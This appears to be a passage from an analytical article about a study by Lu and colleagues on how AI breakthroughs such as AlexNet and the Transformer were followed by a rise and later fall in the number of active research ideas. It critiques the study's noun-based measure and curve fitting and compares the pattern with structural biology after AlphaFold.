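The share of new ideas rose sharply after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and again after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It later declined both times. The number of active ideas followed an S-curve in each period, with a higher ceiling after each breakthrough, but then fell below that ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. In the large language model period, which began in 2022, the number has begun to bend downwards again, though Lu and colleagues say these years are too few for a definite claim.

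They blame concentration, arguing that after a very successful breakthrough, researchers abandon other approaches and the field loses material for the next one. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40 percent in 2017 to over 55 percent in 2025, and 54 percent of researchers' moves between subfields ended in AI. They also measured how unevenly papers were spread over keywords, on a scale where 0 is perfectly even and values near 1 are extremely concentrated. This number had been stable for decades but rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017.

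The rising concentration is easier to trust than the exhaustion of ideas, because nouns are a poor measure of ideas. "Attention", for example, was a common word in computer science long before it named the Transformer's central mechanism, so the method would not have counted it as new in 2017. The method also misses new combinations of familiar words, although Weitzman considered combination the main source of ideas, and it counts fashionable product names. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with phrases instead of single nouns, which partly answers this objection, but a phrase can also go out of fashion while people still use the idea under another name.

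The threshold of ten papers also means that the number of active ideas can rise just because researchers write more. A noun that appears in one abstract out of 20,000 will be in 5 papers if the field publishes 100,000 a year, and in 20 if it publishes 400,000. This effect weakens the finding that each breakthrough raised the ceiling, but it makes the later falls more striking, since they happened while the field was growing.

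The S-curves themselves are weak evidence. The fitted formula has six adjustable numbers for each period, and 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so the formula could fit almost any pattern. The latest downturn may also be partly an artefact of missing data. Whether an idea was stable in 2024 depends on the papers of 2025, and the analysis used a December 2025 copy of the database, which probably lacked some of that year's papers.

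A real fall in the number of active ideas would not necessarily slow progress, because a field can advance quickly by working out one good idea. METR's time horizons show that AI models improved very quickly in the years after the Transformer appeared in 2017. Lu and colleagues worry that the next breakthrough will be harder to find when fewer ideas are active, but their dates show no sign of this yet. AlexNet, the Transformer and the wave of large language models came about five years apart, although three dates are too few to establish a trend.

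If their explanation is right, automated research could make the problem worse. A company may run tens of thousands of agents on one or two models, and the diversity studies suggest that such agents already search a narrower area than people do. But a company can assign some of its agents to unfashionable approaches more easily than it could assign human researchers, who have careers to protect. The researchers who moved into AI were most often in mid-career, with an above-average publication record.

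A similar cycle appeared in structural biology, which studies the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The number of new ideas first peaked as cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules, became precise enough to show nearly single atoms. It peaked again, at a much lower level, after DeepMind's AlphaFold began to predict protein shapes in 2018. The number of active ideas also levelled off and began to fall after the advance in cryo-electron microscopy, but after AlphaFold it grew again, much more strongly than the number of new ideas. Lu and colleagues think this is because AlphaFold's predictions let researchers return to proteins whose shapes they had failed to determine, which revived ideas that had almost disappeared.
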